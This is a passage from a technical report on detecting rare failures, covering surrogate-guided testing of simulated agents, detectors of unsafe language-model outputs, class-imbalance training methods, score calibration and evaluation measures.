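Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, re-tested the predictor on a simulated car that learns to brake before an obstacle. The predictor's performance varied widely and depended on how training had gone. They attribute this to agents not improving steadily, which means the failures in the log may come from agents unlike the final one. Uesato and colleagues' own data fit this explanation. Across 50 versions of the humanoid, reliability rose and fell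 during training, and the last version was not a safe choice.

On average, the predictor still needed far fewer runs than random testing, finding a failure in the harder braking task after 36 runs rather than 22,252. Vardhan and Sztipanovits also fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the starting conditions of known failures and drew new starts from it. Over ten consecutive searches, this method found a failure after an average of 6 runs, compared with 24 for the predictor. The mixture can also learn from each new failure and from cases written by experts. However, it proposes starts that resemble known failures, so it is probably better at finding more failures of the same kind than new kinds. The braking task also has only four starting variables, and fitting such a distribution to hundreds of variables would need far more examples.

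### Surrogates that stand in for the simulator

Uesato and colleagues use the predictor only to choose which cases to run. They still run those cases in the simulator to see whether the agent fails, so an inaccurate predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) relies more heavily on its predictor, using it both to choose cases and to judge which ones fail. The method is for systems that always give the same result from the same input.

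Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at every untested input, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the tested ones. In each round, the algorithm runs the real system on three new inputs and refits the surrogate. Three rules, called acquisition functions, choose the inputs:

- Exploration picks the input where the surrogate is most uncertain.
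- Boundary refinement picks an input where the predicted chance of failure is close to one half.
- Failure sampling draws an input from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, in proportion to how often that input occurs in use.

The first two rules also favour common inputs, though less so with each round. At the end, the algorithm uses the surrogate to predict which inputs on a 500 by 500 grid fail, weights each prediction by how often the input occurs, and adds up the failures. This importance sampling on the surrogate requires no further runs of the real system. If the same input can give different results, the algorithm instead weights the outcomes of the real runs.

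Moss and colleagues tested the three rules, separately and together, on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 runs. Boundary refinement alone had an error of 94%, because it traced the edge of one region and could miss the other. All three rules together had an error of 3.6%, and exploration alone had 4.4%, so most of the accuracy in this problem came from covering the input space. However, 30% of the runs ended in failures when the rules were combined, compared with 4% for exploration alone.

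They then applied the method to a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft, with the approach angle and the distance to the runway as inputs. Of 999 simulated approaches, 571 ended in a missed detection, whereas random testing would have produced about 6. The estimated failure rate was 0.58%, but nobody knows the true rate, so the estimate's error is unknown. The failures were also fairly common for this subject, and there were only two inputs; with ten inputs, a grid of 500 values for each would be too large to use.

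A surrogate can be very accurate on average and still give the wrong failure rate. Suppose a simulated car crashes in 0.01% of runs and passes within a centimetre of a wall, without touching it, in another 0.1%. A surrogate that predicts every distance one centimetre too short has a tiny average error, but it counts all the near misses as crashes and estimates a failure rate of 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. One that predicts every distance a centimetre too long might predict no crashes. Only errors that move a case across the failure boundary affect the estimated rate, and when failures are rare, a small number of these errors can outnumber the real failures.

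Li and Xiu described this problem in 2010 and proposed running the true model near the failure boundary and using the surrogate elsewhere. In the example, the tester would simulate every start with a predicted distance within a centimetre of contact, which should still be a small share of all starts. Boundary refinement also runs the true model near the boundary, but it uses the results to improve the surrogate, whose predictions still determine which starts count as failures. Neither approach helps if the surrogate predicts that a whole failure region is safe by a wide margin. Finding such a region takes exploration, or some random runs chosen without the surrogate.

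### Searching with a weak classifier

A surrogate that only has to guide a search can be quite poor. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, trained classifiers on the training logs of three simulated agents: one parks a car, one walks and one drives. On test data from the same logs, the classifiers had these results:

| Agent | Precision | Recall |
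|---|---|---|
| Parking | 24% | 17% |
| Walking | 62% | 48% |
| Driving | 25% | 12% |

None of these classifiers would make an acceptable safety filter. They could still guide a search, which needs only a rough indication of which changes make a situation more dangerous. The best search started from a configuration that had caused a failure in training, used the classifier's gradients to find the setting that most influenced the score, and changed that setting. It repeated this until time ran out, and only then ran the agent.

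For each agent, Biagiola and Tonella generated 100 configurations this way and compared the results with those from Uesato and colleagues' method, which scores many random configurations and runs the best. The older method found 13 failures in parking, 1 in walking and 5 in driving. Hill climbing, a step-by-step search, found 13, 3 and 11. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of configurations, found 27, 4 and 42.

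In driving, the genetic algorithm's failures were less varied than hill climbing's. Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failures by how the agent had moved and measured how evenly each method's failures were spread over the groups, where 100% is perfectly even. The genetic algorithm scored 13% and hill climbing 87%. A predictor trained on the genetic algorithm's 42 failures might therefore learn less than one trained on hill climbing's 11.

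These results have two limits. Random testing found about one failure per 100 configurations, so the failures were far more common than the humanoid falls that Uesato and colleagues studied. Rerunning old training failures also beat both searches in parking, with 31 failures, although it did worse than both in walking. Developers should probably try rerunning old failures first, since it needs no predictor.

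When the log contains too few failures to train a classifier, a developer may be able to measure how close each safe run came to failing. In a second experiment, the parking log had only 17 usable failures and the driving log 13. Biagiola and Tonella trained a model to predict a continuous quantity instead, such as the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track. Safe runs then also provide information about danger, so the model has thousands of useful examples instead of a dozen. In driving, the search found 10 failures with this model and 3 with the classifier. In parking, it found 3 with each. In walking, where the log had 318 failures, it still found four times as many with the continuous model as with the classifier. Text has no such obvious measure of distance from failure. A judge's score for how close an answer came to being harmful might work, but only if it rises steadily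 as answers get closer to real failures.

The failures found by all these searches can train a predictor. But importance sampling cannot turn them into an estimate of the failure rate, because the chance of selecting each configuration is hard to calculate.

### Unsafe examples for language models

A developer can ask a language model to write unsafe requests and answers. Anthropic trained its first classifiers on text that language models had written from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The developer can generate as many examples as the budget allows, including harms that have never appeared in the log. But a thousand examples that reword twenty scenarios cover only those twenty. A detector may also learn the style of the model that wrote the unsafe examples, particularly if the safe ones come from real users. Having the same model write safe text on neighbouring topics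 stops the detector from relying on that style. The developer still has to check the generated examples, since a model asked for dangerous instructions may produce something harmless.

Another source is a version of the model with fewer safeguards, such as one that has not learned to refuse. It plays the role of Uesato and colleagues' weaker agent. If the final model gives an unsafe answer once in 10,000 prompts and the less safeguarded version once in 20, the same prompts yield 500 times as many unsafe answers. Labelling also becomes much easier. The judge in the running example was wrong about 98% of the outputs it called unsafe. At a base rate of 5%, the same judge would be right about 91% of them. (Developers can also sample from such versions to estimate how often the final model fails, but this requires a correction for the difference between the two.)

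Safety training reduces some kinds of failure more than others. It presumably removes failures caused by blunt requests first and leaves more of those caused by disguised requests. Suppose blunt requests cause 90% of the failures in the less safeguarded version but only 5% in the final model. A detector that catches 99% of the blunt failures and 30% of the disguised ones would have a recall of 92% on the less safeguarded version and 33% on the final model.

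There is some evidence that the ratios between prompts change from model to model. Many of Mishra and colleagues' prompts drew a harmful response from only one of the seven models, and unfamiliar attacks got past Anthropic's first classifiers. The seven models came from several developers, though, and two versions of the same model probably have more failures in common.

### Detectors trained only on safe outputs

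If nobody can supply the right unsafe examples, a developer can model safe outputs and flag whatever looks unusual. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tried this on the internal activations of six language models. Their simpler detector works as follows:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time, converts each response. A typical list has about 16,000 features, with about 100 active.
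2. A clustering algorithm sorts roughly 200,000 safe examples into groups with similar features.
3. The detector keeps only the features that are active most often in the safe data.
4. It scores a new case by its distance, on those features, from the centre of the nearest group.

This detector's AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across the five larger models. AUROC is the chance that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one. A more elaborate version, which learns separate features for each group, had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92. A simple classifier trained with labeled unsafe cases reached 0.97 to 0.99.

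The gap is much wider at a fixed false positive rate. When 5% of safe cases raised an alarm, the elaborate version caught between 45% and 72% of unsafe cases on those models, while the classifier with labels caught 91% to 96%. In the running example, that means 50,000 false alarms for 45 to 72 real failures. This is far too many false alarms for a filter that blocks outputs, but the method could help find training examples, since reviewers would see one unsafe output in every 700 to 1,100 they read instead of one in 10,000.

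Such a detector measures whether a case is unusual, and unusual cases are often harmless. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of ordinary text that had not been in the safe training data, and the simpler detector's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, which means the detector tended to rate unfamiliar harmless text as more suspicious than unsafe text. They then adjusted the scores within each group, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, which raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model.

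This repair is impressive for so few labels, but it means the detector now needs unsafe examples. Those examples also came from the same unsafe data as the test cases, so the experiment doesn't show how well the repaired detector would catch a new kind of failure. Catching new kinds of failure was the reason for avoiding unsafe labels.

Methods that use no labels have a further problem when nearly every example is of one type. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied ways of getting a language model to separate true from false statements without telling it which are which. One test varied the share of correct solutions to school mathematics problems in the training set from 0% to 100%. Existing methods did worse on skewed data than on balanced data. A likely reason is that some of these methods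 look for the most prominent division in the data. When almost all solutions are correct, that division is probably something other than correctness, such as length or style. Wrong answers in mathematics are not unsafe outputs, but these methods would presumably have the same difficulty with a log in which 99.99% of outputs are safe.

### Holding out whole kinds of failure

Testing on a random split of the data cannot show whether a predictor will recognise failures unlike those in its source, because the training and test sets contain the same kinds. Biagiola and Tonella's precision and recall figures have this limitation. Their test cases were a random tenth of the agent's training log, so the figures measure performance on failures from many stages of training, not specifically on those of the finished agent.

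A better test removes one kind of failure at a time. The developer sorts the known failures into kinds, trains the predictor on all but one kind, and sets the threshold so that the predictor flags, say, 0.1% of safe cases. Recall on the missing kind then measures how well the predictor detects failures unlike those it was trained on. The developer repeats this for every kind and compares each result with the recall when that kind is included in training. If recall on disguised answers falls from 90% to 35% when the training data contain none of them, the predictor mostly recognises disguises it was trained on. The lowest recall deserves at least as much attention as the average, since the next new failure may resemble the hardest kind.

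The result depends on how the developer defines a kind. If two kinds differ only in wording, holding one out is hardly different from a random split. For language models, sensible divisions include the type of harm, the method of attack and the source of the example. The developer should test a predictor trained on synthetic text on failures that people found by attacking the real model, even if there are only a few dozen. For simulated agents, Biagiola and Tonella's grouping by movement can define kinds without the developer choosing them beforehand. A developer who trains the predictor on weaker agents can also hold out the later part of the agent's training. If a predictor trained on the first 60% of episodes cannot predict failures in the last 40%, the developer has little reason to trust it on the finished agent.

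The test gives imprecise results when a held-out group is small. If the predictor catches 27 of 30 held-out failures, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. The test also covers only kinds of failure that somebody has already found, which may be easier to recognise than undiscovered kinds. A predictor that fails on a known kind it has not trained on will therefore very likely fail on unknown kinds too, but one that passes may still miss them.

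The same test could settle whether detectors trained only on safe outputs are worth using despite their lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues accept an AUROC 0.04 to 0.08 lower on the larger models so that they don't have to know the unsafe cases in advance. This is worthwhile only if the AUROC of the classifier trained with labels drops by more than that on a kind of failure missing from its training data.

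## Training when almost every example is safe

Suppose a developer trains a predictor on the running example, with 100 unsafe outputs and 999,900 safe ones. Most of the standard ways to compensate for this skew change the predictor's scores a great deal but its ranking of outputs only slightly, so moving the threshold often has the same effect.

### What the skew does to learning

The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression, which gives an output with features x the score

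p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β·x)).

The vector β holds one coefficient per feature, and the intercept α sets the overall level of the scores. Training moves α and β along a gradient, which is the sum over all examples of (y − p) times the example's features, where y is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one. Each example's contribution to the gradient is therefore proportional to its error, y − p.

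If every score starts at 0.5, the 999,900 safe outputs contribute a total of 499,950 to the gradient that pushes the intercept down, while the 100 unsafe outputs contribute only 50 in the opposite direction. The first training steps therefore do little except lower all the scores. This stops when the average score reaches 0.0001, because the two contributions are then equal, at about 100 each. After that, the predictor can improve only by learning which features distinguish safe outputs from unsafe ones.

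A fully trained logistic regression rarely gives a score above 0.5 because few outputs are more likely to be unsafe than safe, not because it is biased against unsafe outputs. A developer who keeps the default threshold of 0.5 will see a predictor that flags almost nothing and may conclude that training failed, when the ranking is fine and only the threshold is too high.

Neural networks are more complicated because they learn from small batches and developers often stop training early. At a base rate of 0.01%, only about one in 300 random batches of 32 examples contains an unsafe output. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. The network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40, common classes from rare ones by step 150, and the two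 rare classes apart at step 183. When the rare classes were given more weight, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

This result applies only loosely to most failure predictors, because they have just two classes. It's more relevant to predictors that also classify the type of harm. They might learn the rarest types last and lose the most accuracy on those types if training stops early.

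### Why the number of unsafe examples matters most

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, worked out how much a logistic regression can learn from skewed data. The setting is one where the share of unsafe examples shrinks towards zero as the data grow, but their number, n₁, still goes to infinity. Write θ for the true values of α and β together and θ̂ for the estimates. The theorem is that

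√n₁ (θ̂ − θ) → N(0, V),

a normal distribution with a fixed covariance matrix V. In plain terms, the standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n₁. In ordinary logistic regression, where the unsafe share stays fixed, they shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n counts all the examples.

Wang checked this with simulated data, increasing n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 while the average number of events rose only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the slope fell about ninefold, which is close to the eightfold rise in events and far from the thousandfold rise in data. In the running example, halving the standard errors would require 400 unsafe outputs instead of 100, and adding another million safe outputs would hardly help.

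The proof covers only logistic regression, though Wang conjectures that the conclusions hold for rare events generally. A linear probe on a language model's activations is a logistic regression, but it can have thousands of features and only 100 unsafe training examples. The theorem assumes a fixed set of features and a growing number of events, so its exact formula is unreliable for such a probe. Still, safe examples probably don't become a good substitute for unsafe ones in larger models.

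The same paper shows that a developer can discard most safe examples with little loss of precision. If the developer keeps every unsafe output and a random sample of the safe ones, the estimates are asymptotically as precise as with the full data, provided the remaining safe outputs still greatly outnumber the unsafe ones. When the features are only weakly related to safety, Wang's formula simplifies, and the variance is (1 + c) times its full-data value, where c is the number of unsafe outputs per safe output kept. Keeping equal numbers of safe and unsafe outputs therefore doubles the variance, while keeping 25 safe outputs for each unsafe one raises it by only 4%.

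Wang's second simulation fits this. With about 400 events among 100,000 cases, keeping a tenth of the non-events (about 25 per event) worked almost as well as keeping them all, while cutting them to roughly the number of events was clearly worse. At the 25-to-1 ratio, training on the 100 unsafe outputs in the running example might require only about 2,500 safe ones, or 0.25% of the log.

Oversampling instead copies the unsafe examples, which adds no information. If each gets a random number of extra copies averaging λ, and the developer weights the results to compensate, this multiplies the variance by 1 + λ/(1 + λ)². The increase is at most 25%, when λ is 1. It occurs because some unsafe examples get more copies than others by chance, so making the same number of copies of each avoids it.

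A better argument for oversampling in neural networks is that it puts unsafe examples into every batch, which may make training steadier and faster. But if the network trains on the same 100 unsafe outputs thousands of times, it may memorise their wording.

### Which safe examples to keep

Wang's result on undersampling requires the developer to choose the safe examples at random. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) shows what can go wrong otherwise. It studies two language tasks, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The usual training sets for these tasks are much less skewed than real data, and their negatives are mostly near misses, such as two different questions on a similar topic.

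On question pairs selected in the same way as the training data, the best model had an F1 score of 80.2%. On all possible pairs, of which about one in 190,000 was a true match, no model had a precision above 3.5% at a recall of 20%. Many of the errors were silly. One model confidently matched a question about seasonal affective disorder with one about puberty, presumably because its training data contained so few obviously unrelated pairs. A safety filter trained only on unsafe requests and tricky harmless ones could make similar mistakes on ordinary traffic.

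Mussmann and colleagues used uncertainty sampling to address this. They trained a model on an initial set of labelled examples, labelled the examples it scored closest to 0.5, retrained it, and repeated the process. The resulting training data were balanced, but the negatives were more informative. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, rose from 2.4% to 32.5% on the questions and from 2.4% to 20.1% on the answers.

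That is a large improvement in ranking, which most of the other methods in this section don't provide. A safety team can do something similar by adding the predictor's own high-scoring false alarms to a random sample of safe outputs. The main drawback is that these borderline outputs are hard to label accurately. Scores are also harder to convert into probabilities because the mixture is no longer a random sample of safe outputs.

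### Class weights in networks that fit the training data

Class weights multiply the loss on each example by a number that depends on its label. The training objective becomes

L = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the ordinary loss and w is usually inversely proportional to the size of the class. In the running example, an unsafe output would count 9,999 times as much as a safe one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a weight of w on unsafe outputs multiplies the odds of every score by w. The ranking stays the same, and a threshold moved by the same factor would flag the same outputs.

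Weights can change the ranking if the model is too simple to fit all the data, because it has to trade errors on one class against errors on the other. Weights can also do harm, since a single safe output mislabelled as unsafe would count as much as 9,999 correctly labelled safe ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis use the square root of the usual weights, which would be about 100 to 1 here, and note that this choice was robust in earlier experiments.

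Because large networks can often fit every training example, weighting the classes can lose most of its effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had mostly disappeared. Networks with different weights agreed with each other on 82% of test images, about as much as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

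Theory about linear models explains why weighting examples may not change the final decision boundary. Once a model separates the two classes perfectly, it can keep reducing its loss by making its scores more extreme. The examples nearest the boundary then account for almost all of the remaining loss, and the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Giving an example a weight of five has the same effect as including five identical copies, which doesn't change which examples are nearest. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account that extends to deep networks.

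Byrd and Lipton deliberately made the classes in the training set unequal and weighted the examples to compensate. Weighting didn't restore the balance of predictions, but removing examples from a class did change it. They suggest this removal, called undersampling, as an alternative to weighting when data is plentiful. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, restored some of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

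Later work has qualified these results in several ways. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the weights' loss of effect to the loss function. The usual cross-entropy loss falls off exponentially as an example gets further from the boundary, so distant examples soon stop mattering. They replaced it with a loss that falls off more slowly, as a power of the distance, and the weights kept their effect. In their experiments, test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy. However, their theory assumes that the classes are equally common in the test data, and they recommend weights near the cube of the imbalance ratio. That would be about a trillion in the running example, so the recommendation is unsuitable for direct use.

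The evidence on regularisation is mixed. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment and found that L2 regularisation helped when the classes were balanced, but not when the training data were imbalanced, as safety data usually are. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which analyses retraining only a network's last layer, shows that if a model has too many parameters relative to the share of rare examples, no choice of weight makes the two classes' error rates equal.

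Weights do sometimes work in deep networks. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, the most extreme weights lost their influence only after more than 100 passes through the data. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also find that weights help early in training and make no difference at the end. So weights probably affect a typical safety classifier, but the size of the effect depends on when training stops. A developer who tries them should save the model at several points and retune the threshold for each version.

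### SMOTE, focal loss and logit adjustment

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new unsafe examples instead of copying old ones. It takes an unsafe example x, picks another unsafe example x′ nearby, and adds the point

x + u(x′ − x),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This may be reasonable for a simulated car that crashes when it starts at 10 or 14 metres per second, since it probably also crashes at 12. But if the failures lie in two separate regions, a point between them may be safe, and SMOTE will still label it unsafe. For text, the method has to work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The midpoint between two embeddings may not correspond to any text at all. SMOTE also can't produce a new kind of failure, because every new point lies between two old ones.

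Applying SMOTE before splitting the data can badly distort test results, because the test set may then contain points interpolated from training examples. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* demonstrates this on random data, where no model can do better than chance. Models had an AUROC of about 0.5 with SMOTE applied correctly, but applying it before the split made them appear to do much better than chance. Simply copying examples before the split can cause the same problem.

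Focal loss, which computer-vision researchers introduced in 2017, reduces the influence of examples that the model already classifies well. If q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ log q,

where γ is often 2. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. Suppose a predictor scores every output in the running example at 0.01. Under cross-entropy, the safe outputs contribute a total loss of about 10,000 and the unsafe ones about 460. With γ = 2, the safe outputs contribute about 1 and the unsafe ones about 450.

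Focal loss may improve the ranking by concentrating training on hard cases. It works badly if many labels are wrong, because a good model's predictions disagree with the wrong labels, so those examples count as very hard. Most of the judge's "unsafe" labels in the running example are false, and focal loss would concentrate on those. It also distorts the scores. With γ = 2, the score that minimizes the loss for an output with a 0.01% chance of being unsafe is about 3%, over 300 times too high.

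Logit adjustment adds a fixed offset for the base rate during training. The model learns a function g(x), and training uses the score

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(g(x) + log(π/(1 − π)))).

In the running example, the offset is −9.2. It accounts for how rare unsafe outputs are, so g only has to learn to weigh the evidence in each output. The developer then removes the offset and flags outputs for which g is above zero.

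If a two-class predictor has its own adjustable intercept, the offset only changes where training starts, and removing it afterwards is the same as lowering the threshold. A good starting point may still save time, since the model can skip the phase in which it lowers all its scores. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues point out that such offsets, like class weights, have no effect on the final model unless the developer stops training early or uses regularisation.

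### Correcting scores for the base rate

After most of these methods, the scores are far too high to read as probabilities. Suppose a share t of the training data was unsafe, the base rate in use is π, and the predictor gives a score of s. Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability s* through its odds:

s*/(1 − s*) = s/(1 − s) × (1 − t)/t × π/(1 − π).

For a predictor trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the middle factor is 1. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, and a base rate of one in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. The corrected odds are 99/9,999, so the probability that the output is unsafe is about 1%.

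| Score after training on equal classes | Probability when one output in 10,000 is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

The correction never changes the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect which outputs a filter can catch at a given false positive rate. But it shows that the useful thresholds lie very close to 1. A system that rounds scores to two decimal places would lose all the differences that matter, so developers should store the log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), instead. The correction then adds one number to the log-odds, which depends on how the developer changed the training.

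| Change in training | Number to add to the log-odds | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a random share k of safe outputs | log k | −9.2 for equal classes |
| Include each unsafe output m times | −log m | −9.2 for equal classes |
| Weight unsafe outputs by w | −log w | −9.2 for full weights, −4.6 for square-root weights |
| Use logit adjustment, then remove the offset | log(π/(1 − π)) | −9.2 |

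Focal loss isn't in the table because it distorts different scores by different amounts. Wang proves that, for undersampled data, training without weights and then correcting the intercept is at least as precise as giving the remaining safe examples extra weight.

Medical statisticians have studied the damage to calibration most closely. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE with logistic regression. According to the summary in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), all three methods made the models greatly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome, and none gave a higher AUROC than leaving the data alone. The methods improved the balance between false positives and false negatives, but only as much as moving the threshold did.

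The same review reports that Carriero and colleagues extended this work to other machine-learning methods in 2025. Models trained without a correction were at least as well calibrated as corrected ones in every scenario. The review also covers a comparison of 1,566 models built on four health databases, where random oversampling and undersampling generally didn't raise AUROC and led to overestimated risks. Many researchers may not notice this miscalibration, since none of the 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and related methods that the review examined reported a measure of calibration. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) attributes some of the interest in these methods to the misleadingly high accuracy of models that always predict the common class.

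SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples of the rare class to the training data, can make a model's predicted probabilities less accurate than simply giving everyone the average risk. *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* reports Brier scores for patients of whom 11% had the disease. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Logistic regression scored 0.076 without SMOTE and 0.130 with it, while giving every patient an 11% risk would score about 0.10.

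Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, recommends recalibrating after resampling whenever somebody will base decisions on the probabilities. This often works well, though not perfectly. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a model trained on oversampled data to predict a heart complication in children with Kawasaki disease predicted nearly 19 times as many cases as occurred. Adjusting only the intercept made the predicted and observed totals equal and cut the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022, but the model still overestimated the highest risks. That is a serious limitation for a safety filter, whose threshold lies among the highest scores. Carriero and colleagues also found that recalibration couldn't always correct the problems resampling caused.

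The formula assumes that only the ratio of the classes changed, and that each class looks the same as in actual use. Random undersampling satisfies this assumption, but adding unsafe examples from a language model or a weaker agent violates it, as does adding specially chosen false alarms. The corrected scores will then have roughly the right scale but may still be badly wrong. These medical models had far fewer features than a language model and predicted much more common events, so the evidence on ranking may not carry over fully. The shift in the scores should carry over, because it follows from Bayes' rule.

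### Comparisons on safety classifiers

Much less evidence comes from safety classifiers themselves. Mishra and colleagues labelled the responses of seven language models and compared six training strategies on five classifiers: ordinary cross-entropy, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. Only 3.7% of their training pairs were harmful, and oversampling and undersampling each raised that share to 20%. For each classifier, they chose the strategy with the highest recall on validation data, using F1 to decide between strategies within 0.02 of each other.

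| Classifier | Selected strategy | AUPRC on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.646 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.685 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.885 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.706 |

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. No strategy was best overall, and the paper gives no scores for the strategies that weren't chosen, so we can't tell from the table how much each one helped. Llama Guard's lead may have nothing to do with its weighted loss. The choices could also be partly due to chance, because the validation set contained only about 190 harmful pairs, and a difference of 0.02 in recall is about four pairs.

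Mishra and colleagues write that plain fine-tuning doesn't work well with so few harmful examples, yet it worked best for the DeBERTa classifier. It raised the classifier's AUPRC from 0.076 to 0.683 without any correction for imbalance. Training on the right labels seems to have mattered far more than the choice of strategy.

In *TWGuard* (April 2026), Chu, Wang and Huang compare natural and balanced training data more directly. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to recognise unsafe prompts written by Taiwanese users. Their natural training set had 16,267 examples, 7.18% of them unsafe, and their balanced one had 2,336. These figures imply that each set had about 1,168 unsafe examples and that the balanced set was made by removing most of the safe ones.

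| Training data | Precision | Recall | Unsafe prompts caught, out of 133 | False alarms, out of 532 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.992 | 0.940 | 125 | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.962 | 0.962 | 128 | 5 |

The error counts here are calculated from the published rates and the size of the test set. The natural version made nine errors and the balanced one made ten. If both versions had the same underlying false positive rate and errors were independent, their false positives would still split at least as unevenly as 1 to 5 about a fifth of the time. The natural training set was also seven times larger, so its advantage may come from the extra safe examples or longer training rather than from the ratio of safe to unsafe examples.

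Part of the difference probably comes from the threshold, since the balanced version flags more prompts of both kinds. In Chu and colleagues' precision-recall plot, the natural version had higher precision at most levels of recall, with an AUPRC of 0.970 against 0.950 for the balanced version. This suggests that the natural version ranks prompts slightly better, which fits Wang's result that balancing the classes wastes some information. But the evidence is weak because the test set had only 133 unsafe prompts.

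If real, the difference in false alarms would matter a great deal at a low base rate. In the running example, the natural version would raise about 1,900 false alarms and the balanced version about 9,400, giving precisions of about 5% and 1%. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because Chu and colleagues drew their safe examples from text that automated tools had already scored as low in toxicity, and real traffic contains harder cases.

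### An order of trials

The evidence favours starting with a simple training method and adding one change at a time. Every comparison should use the same validation data, with safe and unsafe outputs in their natural ratio or weighted to restore it. The developer should compare recall at the same false positive rate and repeat each run with several random seeds, because the seed alone can change many of a network's predictions.

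1. Train without weights or resampling, and set the threshold on validation data according to the costs of misses and false alarms. If the full log is too large, keep all the unsafe outputs and about 25 random safe ones for each, then correct the intercept.
2. Look for more unsafe examples and fix wrong labels. Going from 100 unsafe examples to 400 should roughly halve the standard errors, and no reweighting can do that.
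3. Add the predictor's worst false alarms to the training set, after checking their labels, and keep the random safe examples alongside them.
4. If the network still learns too slowly from the unsafe examples, put a few in every batch or try square-root class weights. Check the results at several stopping points.
5. Try focal loss if the labels are clean and the remaining errors are mostly hard cases. Logit adjustment is also cheap to try, but it may do no more than a better starting intercept.
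6. Leave SMOTE until last, and use it only on numerical inputs where a point between two failures is likely to be a failure too.

A change is worth keeping only if it improves recall by more than recall varies between random seeds. A developer who uses the predictor's scores as probabilities should also correct them for the base rate and check them against a random sample of actual outputs.

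## Choosing a measure and a threshold

Published results for failure predictors usually summarise performance with one number, such as AUROC or F1. The predictor with the highest number may not be the best filter, because the number may depend mostly on thresholds that no filter could use, or on how many unsafe cases the test set contains. After picking a predictor, the developer must set its threshold, and some methods for this require calibrated scores.

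### Five measures applied to two detectors

Two hypothetical detectors score the million outputs in the running example. Detector A gives 90 of the 100 unsafe outputs higher scores than any safe output, and scores the other 10 at random. Detector B gives all 100 unsafe outputs nearly the same score, which is above the scores of 95% of the safe outputs and below the rest.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
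|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AUPRC | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Highest F1 at any threshold | 0.95 | 0.004 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 90% | 0% |
| Recall at a 6% false positive rate | 91% | 100% |
| Precision at a 6% false positive rate | 0.15% | 0.17% |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so results from different test sets are easier to compare. But it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, and only very low rates would be acceptable in a filter. Performance at false positive rates below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to a detector's AUROC.

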